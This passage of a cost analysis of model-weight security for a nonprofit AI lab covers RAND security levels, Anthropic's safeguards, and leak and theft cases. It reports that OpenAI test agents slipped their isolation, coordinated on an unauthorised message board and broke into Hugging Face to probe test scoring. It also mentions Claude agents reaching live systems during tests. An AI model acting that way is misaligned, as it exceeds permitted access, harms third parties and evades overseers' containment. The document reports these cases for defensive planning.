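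The lab would have to hire its own inspectors, which isn't expensive compared with its other bills. The Pentagon estimates $52,056 for the outside team that assesses a larger organisation at Level 2, and the cloud provider that reported only its assessor's fee paid $367,000. The lab can't buy the authority of a government judgement, which a donor or a company lending its weights might want. A company could send its own auditors instead.

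### Why small organisations pay more for the same certificate

Proving compliance costs a small organisation almost as much as a large one. Three years of CMMC Level 2 certification cost a small firm 89 percent of what they cost a larger one, which is about $5,200 per employee for a small firm of 20 and $59 for a larger firm of 2,000. For the simplest check, the Level 1 self-assessment, the small firm pays more, $5,977 against $4,042. The Pentagon assumes the small firm hires an outside provider at $260.28 an hour for work that a larger firm gives to its own staff.

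A certificate that costs about $100,000 is a serious expense for a machine shop with 20 employees, but only 0.02 percent of the example lab's computing budget. The lab is short of people, not money, so finding the two dozen security specialists is harder for it than paying for the certificate.

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, looked at this problem across seven US security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemical sites, health records and payment cards. Their study, also from RAND, draws on the regimes' records and 17 interviews, though few of the interviewees worked at AI labs. They warn that very strict rules could favour rich companies and keep small ones out of the field. One of the two principles they recommend is proportionality, which means fitting the requirements to an organisation's risk and capacity.

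For model weights, those two tests give opposite answers. A lab with 200 staff has less capacity than a large company, but a frontier-capable model is no less dangerous when a small lab holds it. The history of the electricity grid and payment cards suggests that the danger would matter more than the lab's capacity. Mitch and colleagues describe how both industries set common standards because one careless member could put all the others at risk. If the AI companies did the same, they'd have little reason to set a lower standard for a nonprofit that held a copy of one company's weights.

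Mitch and colleagues also suggest a cheaper option, in which the government would let AI developers use its penetration testers and vetting programmes without imposing a full set of rules. Access to the vetting programmes would probably help the lab most.

### Compliance isn't the same as resistance

These prices are for complying with a standard, which may not stop an attacker. The Pentagon created CMMC because contractors were declaring that they met SP 800-171 when many didn't. A 2019 audit by the Pentagon's inspector general found that contractors had not consistently put the required protections in place. From at least January 2020 to February 2022, US agencies saw Russian state hackers regularly target contractors cleared for classified work. The hackers obtained information about weapons development, vehicle specifications and communications plans, according to the 2024 rule in the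 Federal Register.

These thefts are a warning for SL3 more than for SL5. They show that a contractor can hold a government clearance and still lose valuable files from its ordinary network. They don't show that anyone got into a SCIF, because the stolen material was sensitive but unclassified. Nor do they show that SP 800-171 fails when an organisation actually follows it, since the audit gives good reason to think that some of the victims didn't.

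Outside checks help only if the checkers are good. Mitch and colleagues cite tests of the scanning tools used to certify companies that handle payment cards. Some tools missed known flaws, and companies received certificates despite serious unfixed weaknesses. The regime for health records had too few inspectors. Their number fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, reaching 60 at one point, while reported incidents and complaints rose. Mitch and colleagues couldn't say which kind of regime produces the best security, because organisations publish too little about how well their defences work.

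There is no published figure for how much resistance to attack a dollar of compliance buys. These prices are more useful for budgeting work with a clear result, such as building a shielded room, staffing a guard post or employing a specialist. The lab should also budget for its outside red team, because a certificate can't provide the evidence that red team results do.

### Nuclear sites guard objects, and weights can be copied

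Nuclear sites are the obvious comparison for anyone who thinks advanced AI could be as dangerous as nuclear material. Frontier labs resemble nuclear plant operators in one respect: left to themselves, they have too little reason to spend on safety, because much of the harm from a failure falls on other people. For a nuclear plant, those are the people who live nearby, so the US government makes certain safeguards a condition of the licence, as Mitch and colleagues describe.

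But nuclear sites spend their money on a different problem. They guard objects that are heavy and dangerous to handle. A thief has to carry them past armed guards, and the next inventory shows that they are missing. Someone stealing a model's weights can copy them over a network without going near the site, or carry a copy out on a drive in a pocket. An inventory won't reveal the theft because the original is still there.

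For that reason, scaling down a nuclear site's security budget to the size of a lab would probably allot too much to guards and barriers and too little to controls on software, networks and authorised staff. The parts that carry over are the measures against armed or covert entry, such as fences, guard posts and a second person in the room. They matter for weights because someone with physical access to a server can defeat much of the hardware protection now on sale.

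A nuclear site can plan for an attack that is visible while it happens, and its guards can delay the attackers until more guards arrive. A lab may not see a theft in progress, because slow copying over the network could take months, and the people best placed to notice it are analysts reading logs. At the Pentagon's rate, staffing one analyst seat around the clock would cost about $854,000 a year in labour, more than an armed post.

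### AI clusters outgrow and outpace classified rooms

A classified computer room is usually used for the same kind of work over time. Its accreditation depends on what inspectors find when they review the design, visit the site and test the finished room. An AI lab keeps installing new processors, rewiring the network for the next training run and changing its software daily, and each change can undo something an inspector approved.

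In the CMMC estimates, yearly maintenance for a larger organisation costs about a fifth as much as set-up, as if the organisation redid the work every five years. If the example lab replaced its processors every three years and had to redo the matching security work each time, a third would be a better guess. Maintenance would then cost about $7 million a year instead of $4.12 million.

Some security costs hardly grow with the size of the cluster. One guard post can watch a hall with 1,000 processors or 10,000, and a research team can write one set of approved tools for both. Inspection costs, however, grow with the number of devices. If the weekly tampering check at SL5 took five minutes per device and the lab had 2,000 servers and switches, the checks would take about 167 hours a week. That is more than four full-time inspectors, not counting the second person who has to be present.

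## What frontier companies protect against, and what the law asks

Frontier AI companies already face the example lab's problem, but none appears to publish a security budget. They do publish policies in which they name the attackers they plan for, and they occasionally disclose how many people work on security. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has disclosed enough to compare its protections with RAND's levels and to work out a few rough prices.

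### The thieves Anthropic plans for

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary and covers catastrophic risks. Its early versions required stricter "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs) for more dangerous models. The company activated the third level, ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It did so as a precaution because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

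ASL-3 differs from RAND's SL3. The table compares the attackers described in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) with RAND's levels.

| Attacker | Does ASL-3 aim to stop it? | First RAND level that does |
|---|---|---|
| Hacktivists, organised criminals, terrorists, corporate spies | Yes | SL3 or lower |
| Employee with no access to systems that process the weights | Yes | SL3 |
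| Employee who has that access or can request it | No | SL3 |
| State hackers using broad, untargeted techniques | Yes | No direct equivalent |
| State hackers who target the company with new methods or a recruited insider | No | SL4 or SL5 |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources | No | No direct equivalent |

The biggest difference concerns insiders. RAND's SL3 covers a disgruntled employee with significant access. Anthropic classes anyone with access to the weight systems as a "sophisticated" insider and puts them out of scope, so ASL-3 does not cover the people best placed to take the weights. According to its version history, Anthropic widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025, the month ASL-3 took effect. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic does put controls on its trusted staff, but it doesn't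 claim that those controls would stop a determined insider.

Anthropic excluded targeted state attacks because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase a state's ability to do harm. That expectation is reasonable for weapons, since a state with its own laboratories has less need of a chatbot's help, but it is much less convincing for a model that is good at hacking or AI research, which a state might want badly. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that offensive hacking isn't one of the four threats the policy is built around, although it influenced more of that report's changes than anything else. If the example lab copied Anthropic's list of attackers, it would also be assuming that its own model would not meaningfully increase a state's ability to do harm.

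Cloud providers are another weak point. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an essay by an outside critic, argues that Anthropic's promise to stop corporate spies has to cover spies at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic's 2025 report requires outside companies that host its models to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders and logs of who did what. Whether that is enough depends on how well the hosts comply, which an outsider can't check. A lab that owned its machines would avoid this problem.

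### The controls and the people behind them

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard added more than 100 security controls. Employees who need access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval when they make the request. Access then expires automatically. Company laptops run only approved software, and sensitive code changes need extra review, though Claude helps check the routine ones. A small lab could copy most of this cheaply, since Anthropic describes nearly all of it as established practice at other careful companies.

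Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 in October 2024. The plans included fake weights as bait for intruders, sweeps of its offices for listening devices, and research tools that don't give direct access to the weights. ASL-3 took effect seven months later, which fits RAND's estimate that an organisation needs six to 12 months to reach SL3. The comparison is loose, because many of the planned measures were already in place and ASL-3 requires less protection against insiders than SL3 does.

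Anthropic says in its post announcing *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that it carried out ASL-3 "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", but it gives no figure. A cost that is reasonable for Anthropic may not be reasonable for the example lab. Anthropic has since raised $65 billion in a single funding round, which would pay for 130 years of the lab's computing.

Headcount is a more useful measure. In May 2025, 5.2 percent of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related roles, just inside the 5 to 10 percent that its standard called for. At the example lab, 5.2 percent would be ten people, who would cost about $2 million a year at the Pentagon's rate for experienced IT specialists. RAND's benchmark for any organisation that small is two dozen. That is the safer number, because tasks such as reading logs at night and reviewing code don't shrink in proportion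 to the staff.

Outside auditors reviewed Anthropic's first ASL-3 design and suggested important improvements. The company also held several general security certificates, and it hires people to attack its systems, but its report doesn't include what those attackers managed to do. The report lists "exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the things still to reduce, but doesn't include how many there were. A donor couldn't tell from the report whether a criminal group would fail to steal the weights.

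### What Anthropic will do alone, and what it wants from everyone

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) began separating what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The latest version found, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July and keeps that division.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | What it recommends for the industry |
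|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses | Probably about SL4, depending on the likely attackers |
| Fully automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Research into extreme security, and central records of all critical development work | Probably about SL4, plus controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

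SL4 appears only in the last column. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the recommendations there on its own, but would follow them if it were confident that other relevant developers were doing the same. It argues that if a careful company stops to build protections while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its influence.

That argument has some force about theft. If a rival's equally good model is easier to steal, better security at one company may only lead the thief to steal the rival's model instead. The argument is weaker for whoever holds the best model, because a thief can't get an equally good one elsewhere. It is also weaker for a nonprofit than for a company, since the example lab isn't competing for customers. But a lab that falls far behind may lose the frontier model that justified its existence.

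Anthropic also recommends a lower security level for models that automate AI research than other specialists want. Thiergart and colleagues treat the automation of AI research as the main reason to have SL5. Anthropic would set the requirement by the strongest plausible attacker outside a credible industry-wide safety regime, so its recommendation of "about SL4" could rise. The example lab shouldn't treat SL4 as settled for such a model.

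### Isolated networks and the 2027 deadline

The company has also explored security closer to SL5. In April 2026 it was planning a very small version of its research environment with isolated networks, to see how much extreme security would slow people down. In May it moved resources from that project to hardening its systems more generally. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of past targets, records that early discussions had left the company sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

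Anthropic reported some further progress in its safety roadmap, updated on 19 October 2026. It had built prototype environments and run real workloads in them to test how much productivity would be lost. It had also listed the controls it would need and begun to implement them, and it planned to run some finished models in isolated environments soon. It had not focused on the physical security those environments would also need.

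The update doesn't give a figure for how much productivity Anthropic lost in these tests. That figure would be useful to the example lab, which has no customers to serve but whose researchers would have to work under the same restrictions as Anthropic's.

Anthropic considered studying whether it could use confidential computing throughout a model's development, but did not select that project in April. It chose instead to work on checking that an answer came from a particular set of weights, mainly to catch sabotage. The prototype runs on live traffic, and the company now signs all its internal token traffic. This suggests that cryptographic checks on a model's output can work at large scale, although Anthropic hasn't tested them as a defence against theft.

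Anthropic thinks its AI systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, but it aims to complete only a "strong majority" of its listed improvements against theft and tampering by 1 July 2027. A dangerous model could therefore be built before the protections are in place. A nonprofit can avoid this by making security a condition of starting the training run, though its processors may stand idle while it waits.

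### Engineers moved and work paused

In the summer of 2026, after its models had broken into real systems during security tests, Anthropic disclosed that it had temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work during an earlier company-wide push, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents the move as new, so its timing is unclear.

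At the Pentagon's rate for staff, 150 experienced specialists cost about $2.5 million a month. The rate is probably too low for engineers at a frontier company. Neither article gives the length of the push, but two months at this rate would cost slightly more than the example lab would spend in a year on its two dozen security staff.

The lab could not do the same with its own people. Reassigning 150 of them would take three-quarters of its staff, and it has no product team to borrow from. It would have to bring in contractors, and 150 of them would cost about $6.8 million a month at the Pentagon's outside rate. It would also have to vet them before they touched anything important, so a contract signed in advance would be more useful than money held in reserve.

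Anthropic also reduced the number of people with standing access to systems that hold weights, and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. Both are basic measures by RAND's standards. The second came surprisingly late, since the company had announced limits on outgoing data in May 2025. Before the block, at least some of its clusters could probably still open outside connections that nobody had specifically approved.

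Pauses also cost money. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company halted outside cybersecurity tests of its models and, for several weeks, stopped using some riskier training environments (simulated tasks on which a model practises). If a similar problem made the example lab stop all its computing for three weeks, the lab would waste about $29 million, nearly six times the yearly cost of its security team. This is a high estimate, because Anthropic paused only part of its work. The lab should keep some harmless work ready for its processors in case it has to stop the rest.

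### Safeguards that were on paper but not running

A list of controls is useful only if the company knows whether they work. For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic did not notice that its filters against biological weapons were not running on any traffic from the platforms where people rate its models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges.

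The gap in those filters shows that a company can describe a safeguard in detail and believe it is on while a whole category of traffic bypasses it. The filters protect against misuse, so the gap doesn't show that anyone could have taken the weights. A letter from Rep. Casar's office makes a similar complaint about the break-ins during tests. The first break-in went unnoticed for about three months, and Anthropic started looking two days after OpenAI disclosed a failure of its own.

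Both cases are public partly because Anthropic disclosed them, and a company that disclosed less might look safer without being safer. The lesson for the lab is to pay someone to test regularly that each control is on everywhere it should be. One full-time specialist might be enough.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the industry as a whole

Anthropic's policy first appeared in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months. Nevo criticised both companies' policies in his essay for IFP. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties, which would not protect against criminal syndicates or insiders. He wrote that OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

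Those criticisms are from 2025, and these policies change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. OpenAI set out plans for tighter security in its August 2026 account of its own incident, and it published a review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Nevo's criticism is therefore better evidence of how little the companies were willing to promise in 2025 than of how well they protect their weights now.

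In her May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, with some of the most advanced perhaps starting on SL4 and others much lower. She said that this was her own estimate and that nobody had stated it publicly. It is an informed guess, because she works with these companies, but she didn't say which labs were at which level or describe any test.

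Anthropic's policy fits her estimate fairly well. ASL-3 is meant to stop roughly the same outside criminals as SL3, but it commits the company to less protection against its own trusted staff. If a company with far more money than the example lab was still around SL3 in 2025, the lab should doubt any plan to reach SL4 quickly and cheaply. But the companies' slow progress doesn't prove that SL4 is unaffordable, because they also have customers to serve and rivals to keep up with. Thiergart also thinks only SL5 requires industry and government to work together.

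### What the law asks

Governments have begun to turn these voluntary policies into requirements. According to Anthropic, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the EU's AI Act have started to require frontier developers to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic describes these as transparency measures and says it publishes much more in its own roadmap than existing legislation requires.

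A duty to publish a security plan would cost the lab much less than a duty to reach a particular security level. Suppose the lab wrote a risk report every three to six months, as Anthropic's policy requires, and each report took four people a month to write. At the Pentagon's staff rate, two to four reports a year would cost roughly $135,000 to $270,000. The higher sum would pay for little more than one security specialist, so publishing would hardly affect the lab's budget.

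Whether a law covers the example lab depends on how the law defines a developer. If the definition is based on the computing power used in training, the lab would have the same status as a company that trained the same model. If it is based on revenue, the lab might not be covered because it sells nothing, though that could depend on whether gifts and grants count as revenue. The lab's lawyers need to check each law before the lab budgets for a legal duty or assumes that it is exempt.

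An exemption would save the lab some paperwork, but its weights would be just as dangerous. Anthropic wants rules that spare smaller developers unnecessary work, an aim that suits a small company with a modest model better than a small lab with a frontier-capable one.

US law may also change. In a 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic argues that Congress should leave state laws in place unless it passes federal rules at least as strong as the proposal's strongest measures. Thiergart suggests rewarding security instead, for example by giving companies cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations once they reach a certain level of security. Cheaper power could be valuable to the lab because it spends most of its money on computing. Unlike a tax break, it would also help an organisation that makes no profit.

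A lab that borrows a company's weights may face stricter terms in its contract than in any statute. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to run penetration tests, have several people review code and control who can approve access. Since August 2026, it has required outside organisations that test its unreleased models with weaker cyber safeguards to work without internet access by default, check the isolation before every test and monitor the model continuously. A company would probably ask for more than these testing conditions before handing over its weights.

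## Recorded leaks, thefts and break-ins

In the clearest public cases of near-frontier weights leaking, the developer had given copies to outsiders, so nobody had to break in. RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly, citing Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. Most other public cases involve design documents, source code or unauthorised use of a model, but weights could leave the example lab by some of the same routes.

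### Copies given to outsiders

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and let approved researchers download the weights. It considered applicants case by case, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. On 3 March, about a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted the files on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. The files went out as a torrent, which people download from one another's computers, so Meta had no single server to shut down. The leaker was presumably an approved researcher or someone who got a copy from one.

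The largest of the four versions had 65 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up 130 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second office connection could send in under 20 minutes.

Meta vetted the people it gave the model to but did little to stop them from passing the file on. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), asked Meta how many researchers it had approved and by what criteria. They also asked whether it had considered letting researchers use the model through an interface or in a restricted environment run by Meta, either of which would have kept the weights on Meta's machines. Meta defended its approach as a balance between responsibility and openness. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in the worst position, with a model still fairly closed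 to the general public but available to any malicious person who looked for it.

The second leak came from a customer. On about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and code. The model came close to GPT-4 on one benchmark. VentureBeat reports that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed within days that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. He described it as an old model that Mistral had distributed quite openly. Mistral doesn't seem to have tried to get it back. In a comment on the post, Mensch suggested that the user might consider giving credit, and the files were still up when VentureBeat wrote about them.

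Mistral had watermarked the copy with a hidden mark of its origin. A watermark can help trace a leak and may discourage people from leaking, but it can't stop anyone from downloading the leaked file. The copy was also compressed and still performed well enough to excite researchers, which supports RAND's advice to assume that a thief would settle for a compressed copy. If the model had 70 billion parameters, as its name suggests, a 4-bit version would be only 35 gigabytes.

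A nonprofit that shared its weights with academic partners would recreate the conditions of both leaks. Suppose the example lab gave copies to partners at several universities, and 50 people had access, each with a 1 percent chance of leaking the model in a given year. The chance of at least one leak would be about 40 percent a year, even if the lab's own building were perfectly secure. University computers would also be easier for an outside thief to break into than the lab's enclave.

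The lab could instead run its partners' experiments on its own machines and send back the results. That would take staff time and slow the partners down, but it would cost far less than raising every university to SL3.

### Insiders at Google and xAI

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The files covered Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that links thousands of chips into one supercomputer. As far as the charges show, they did not include model weights. During that time, Ding was discussing a senior job with one Chinese technology company and founding another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded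 the files to his own computer.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August, a judge threw out the espionage convictions, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. The judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, while he was copying the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

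The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September, the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay Google more than $189,000 in restitution. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* puts his fine at $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts it at $2,500.

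Ding was a disorganised thief, yet he kept copying for about eleven months. Google evidently had no control that blocked uploads to a personal account or flagged them in time. The traffic may have looked ordinary because the account was on Google's own cloud service. Prosecutors said that Ding had an intern use his identity card while he was in China, so that he would appear to be at the office. Comparing badge records with his logins might have caught that.

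Limits on outgoing data would not have helped much, because 2,000 pages come to about 6 megabytes as plain text, less than 1 percent of the example lab's cap of 0.8 gigabytes a day. The lab's designs and research notes need other protection, mainly limits on who can open them and alerts when someone opens an unusual number of them.

The later suits are harder to weigh because most of the public information comes from one side. In August 2025, xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports xAI's claim that Li sold about $7 million of employee shares, quit three days later and planned to take secrets to OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's follow-up, *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025), says he is accused of taking the "entire code base".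 xAI says that he deleted logs and renamed files to hide the copying, and that he later admitted the theft in a handwritten document with his lawyer present.

According to PPC Land, xAI found the alleged copying in routine security reviews after Li had left. Such a review may be enough for source code, since a court can order its return and a rival company has a reason not to be caught using it. The review would come too late for weights that had already reached someone outside the court's jurisdiction.

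Such reviews are cheap, though. If 30 of the example lab's 200 staff left each year and a specialist spent two working days on each person's records, the work would cost about $47,000 a year at the Pentagon's staff rate. But Li allegedly copied files before anyone knew he was leaving, and Ding did most of his copying long before he resigned. The lab therefore can't rely on extra checks during a notice period, and the limits on copying weights have to apply to everyone all the time.

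Suing the alleged recipient of stolen secrets is also difficult. xAI brought a separate suit against OpenAI, which Judge Rita Lin permanently dismissed on 15 June 2026. According to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), she held that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. She worried that a looser rule could make employers liable whenever they asked an applicant about past work, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. A nonprofit shouldn't expect a lawsuit to cover its losses after a theft.

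Apple's 2026 suit concerns hardware designs, but any lab could have the security gap Apple alleges. Apple says that Chang Liu, an engineer who left for OpenAI, kept a company laptop and used a software bug to keep reading its file servers, and that a colleague still at Apple helped him, according to The Straits Times' *‘LOL, I found out I can access the network storage’*. OpenAI says it has no interest in other companies' secrets. It has since accused a former employee of taking files about an unreleased device to Apple, which says the claim lacks evidence, according to The News International's *OpenAI vs. Apple*. Collecting laptops and closing accounts on a person's last day costs almost nothing. Help from a current employee is harder to prevent, because closing Liu's account would not have removed his colleague's access.

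### Suppliers and borrowed access

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would let a limited number of companies test Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was not releasing to the public. A small group from a private online forum gained access the same day, Bloomberg reported, citing documents and a person familiar with the matter (Reuters, *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). The group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web.

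The group got in through two other companies. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026) reports that the group then guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had earlier obtained from Mercor, a start-up that helps train AI models. The group kept using Mythos, though reportedly not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its story on 21 April. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had gone beyond the contractor's environment.

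None of these accounts suggests that the group obtained the weights. People who can only send questions to a model lose access when its owner closes their accounts, so Anthropic could still fix the problem. The case is more worrying for what it suggests about access control. If someone with a contractor's login could reach the model by guessing its location, the system probably did not check whether that person had permission to use it. That check is ordinary good practice, as is changing names and addresses after a supplier loses information about them.

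The example lab can avoid most of this risk because it has no customers and doesn't need to give contractors remote access. Contractors who help train or test its model could work on site under the same rules as staff. The lab would then have to vet them, but it wouldn't have to inspect the security of each contractor's network.

Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, spoke to national security officials and data-centre operators. They heard of an attack on a leading US technology company's AI data centre in which the attacker stole intellectual property, according to Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. The public account doesn't name the company or the attacker, or say whether the stolen property included weights, so it is too vague to teach much about controls. A former OpenAI researcher also told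 the Harrises of two flaws that could have let a state steal weights. Colleagues had reported one of them on the company's internal chat, but it went unfixed for months. OpenAI replied that the claims appeared outdated. If the account is right, OpenAI knew about the reported flaw and lacked only somebody with the authority and time to fix it.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The attackers in July 2026 were AI agents, which are models that can use tools and carry out many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face, the website where the Mistral model had appeared. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI called it an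 "unprecedented cyber incident". Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, reports that the FBI declined to comment while others called for more transparency.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than steal the answers.

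Nobody had to recruit, pay or train these attackers. If all 700 agents worked for all three days, they put in 2,100 agent-days, the same amount of working time as ten people working every day for seven months. That is roughly the effort of an OC3 operation, in three days. The comparison covers only effort, since an agent may be much better or worse than a person at a given task. But it suggests that the lab's defenders may have to respond within hours to an operation that RAND expected to take months.

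Hugging Face also hosted other people's models. A break-in at a host could expose files belonging to many owners, which makes hosts attractive to a thief who wants weights. A lab that put a private copy of its model on an outside platform, even for a short collaboration, would depend on the platform's security as well as its own.

The example lab could also be in OpenAI's position, since it would run agents built on its own capable model and might test their ability to hack as part of its research. The isolated enclave would help contain those agents as well as keep thieves out. Somebody would also have to watch what the agents do to one another inside it, because the isolation that failed at OpenAI included the barriers between agents.

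### No confirmed theft by a state

As of autumn 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing the weights of a closed frontier model. The public accusations against Chinese companies mostly concern distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in September three US agencies warned about distillation. After one such campaign in July, OpenAI said nobody had compromised its databases (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*).

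The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no theft has happened. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. Outsiders can't check that claim, but it is credible because a state that steals weights wants to use them quietly. RAND also says that most skilled, persistent attackers remain undetected for years, by which time several newer models may have overtaken the stolen one.

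Some invented numbers show how little the silence should change anyone's mind. Suppose somebody starts out believing that there is a 30 percent chance that a state has stolen such a model, and that 90 percent of these thefts stay secret. Hearing of no theft should lower their estimate only to about 28 percent:

0.3 × 0.9 ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 0.28

If only half of such thefts stayed secret, the same absence of public reports would lower the estimate to about 18 percent. The argument therefore depends on how often these thefts become public, and the best available evidence on that is the experts' testimony.

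The Google case also suggests that the public may never learn whether a state was involved in a theft, even when the company catches the thief. Prosecutors had the files, Ding's statements to investors and his application to a Chinese government talent programme, but the judge found that they had not proved he meant to benefit the government when he took the files.

### Which controls to buy first

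The table matches each case to the controls that would probably have stopped it or made it much smaller. The judgements in the last column are rough because the public accounts leave out most technical details.

| Case | Control that would probably have helped | Does it need SL4 or above? |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Researchers use the model on Meta's machines and never hold the file | No |
| Mistral's model | Customers get answers through an interface instead of a copy | No |
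| Google's documents | Blocks on uploads to personal accounts, and alerts for unusual copying | No |
| xAI's code (alleged) | Limits on how much code one person can copy, with review before the copying | No |
| Apple's designs (alleged) | Closing accounts and collecting laptops when staff leave | No, though a helpful colleague is harder to stop |
| Mythos | Checking each user's permission for each model | No |
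| Hugging Face | Isolation that works around the agents, and faster detection at the target | Unclear |
| Unnamed US data centre | Unknown | Unclear |

The lab should first decide who gets a copy of the weights. That decision requires little spending and would have prevented both known leaks of near-frontier weights. One or two members of the security team could then handle the routine work of closing accounts, reviewing departures and fixing reported flaws. The limits on copying are part of SL3 and cost more.

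The public cases are not a fair sample of thefts, so they don't show that SL3 is enough. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became known because the leakers published the files, and the group using Mythos showed it to a reporter. A careful thief would do neither, so the record underrepresents professionals. Outside AI, RAND lists US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft among the victims of severe breaches despite heavy spending on security. The case for SL4 has to rest on that wider history and on how much a state would want the model.

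The cheap controls still come first for a lab worried about state attackers. An intelligence service that found a partner's forgotten copy of the weights or a former employee's still-active account would use it too, and could save its rarer methods for another target.

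## A worked security budget for a nonprofit

Security would cost the example lab roughly $16 million to $63 million a year at SL3, $56 million to $204 million at SL4, and $127 million to $403 million at SL5. These totals are rough because many of the inputs are assumptions. The calculation is more useful for showing which costs matter and how much the lab could save by holding its model elsewhere or not holding one.

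### The formula

The yearly cost is the sum of five terms:

yearly cost = B ÷ L + S + T + C + R

- B is the one-off cost of secure buildings and equipment, including the engineering work to rewrite research software. L is their useful life in years.
- S is the yearly cost of security staff, including guards and the people who vet employees.
- T is the yearly cost of outside testing, meaning audits and hired attackers.
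- C is the value of the computing that protection uses up.
- R is the value of the research time that restrictions use up.

The lab has to find new money for B, S and T. C and R are losses, because the lab pays for the same processors and researchers but gets less work out of them. Neither loss appears in the security department's accounts, so a donor who looks only at those accounts will miss both.

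### Choosing the inputs

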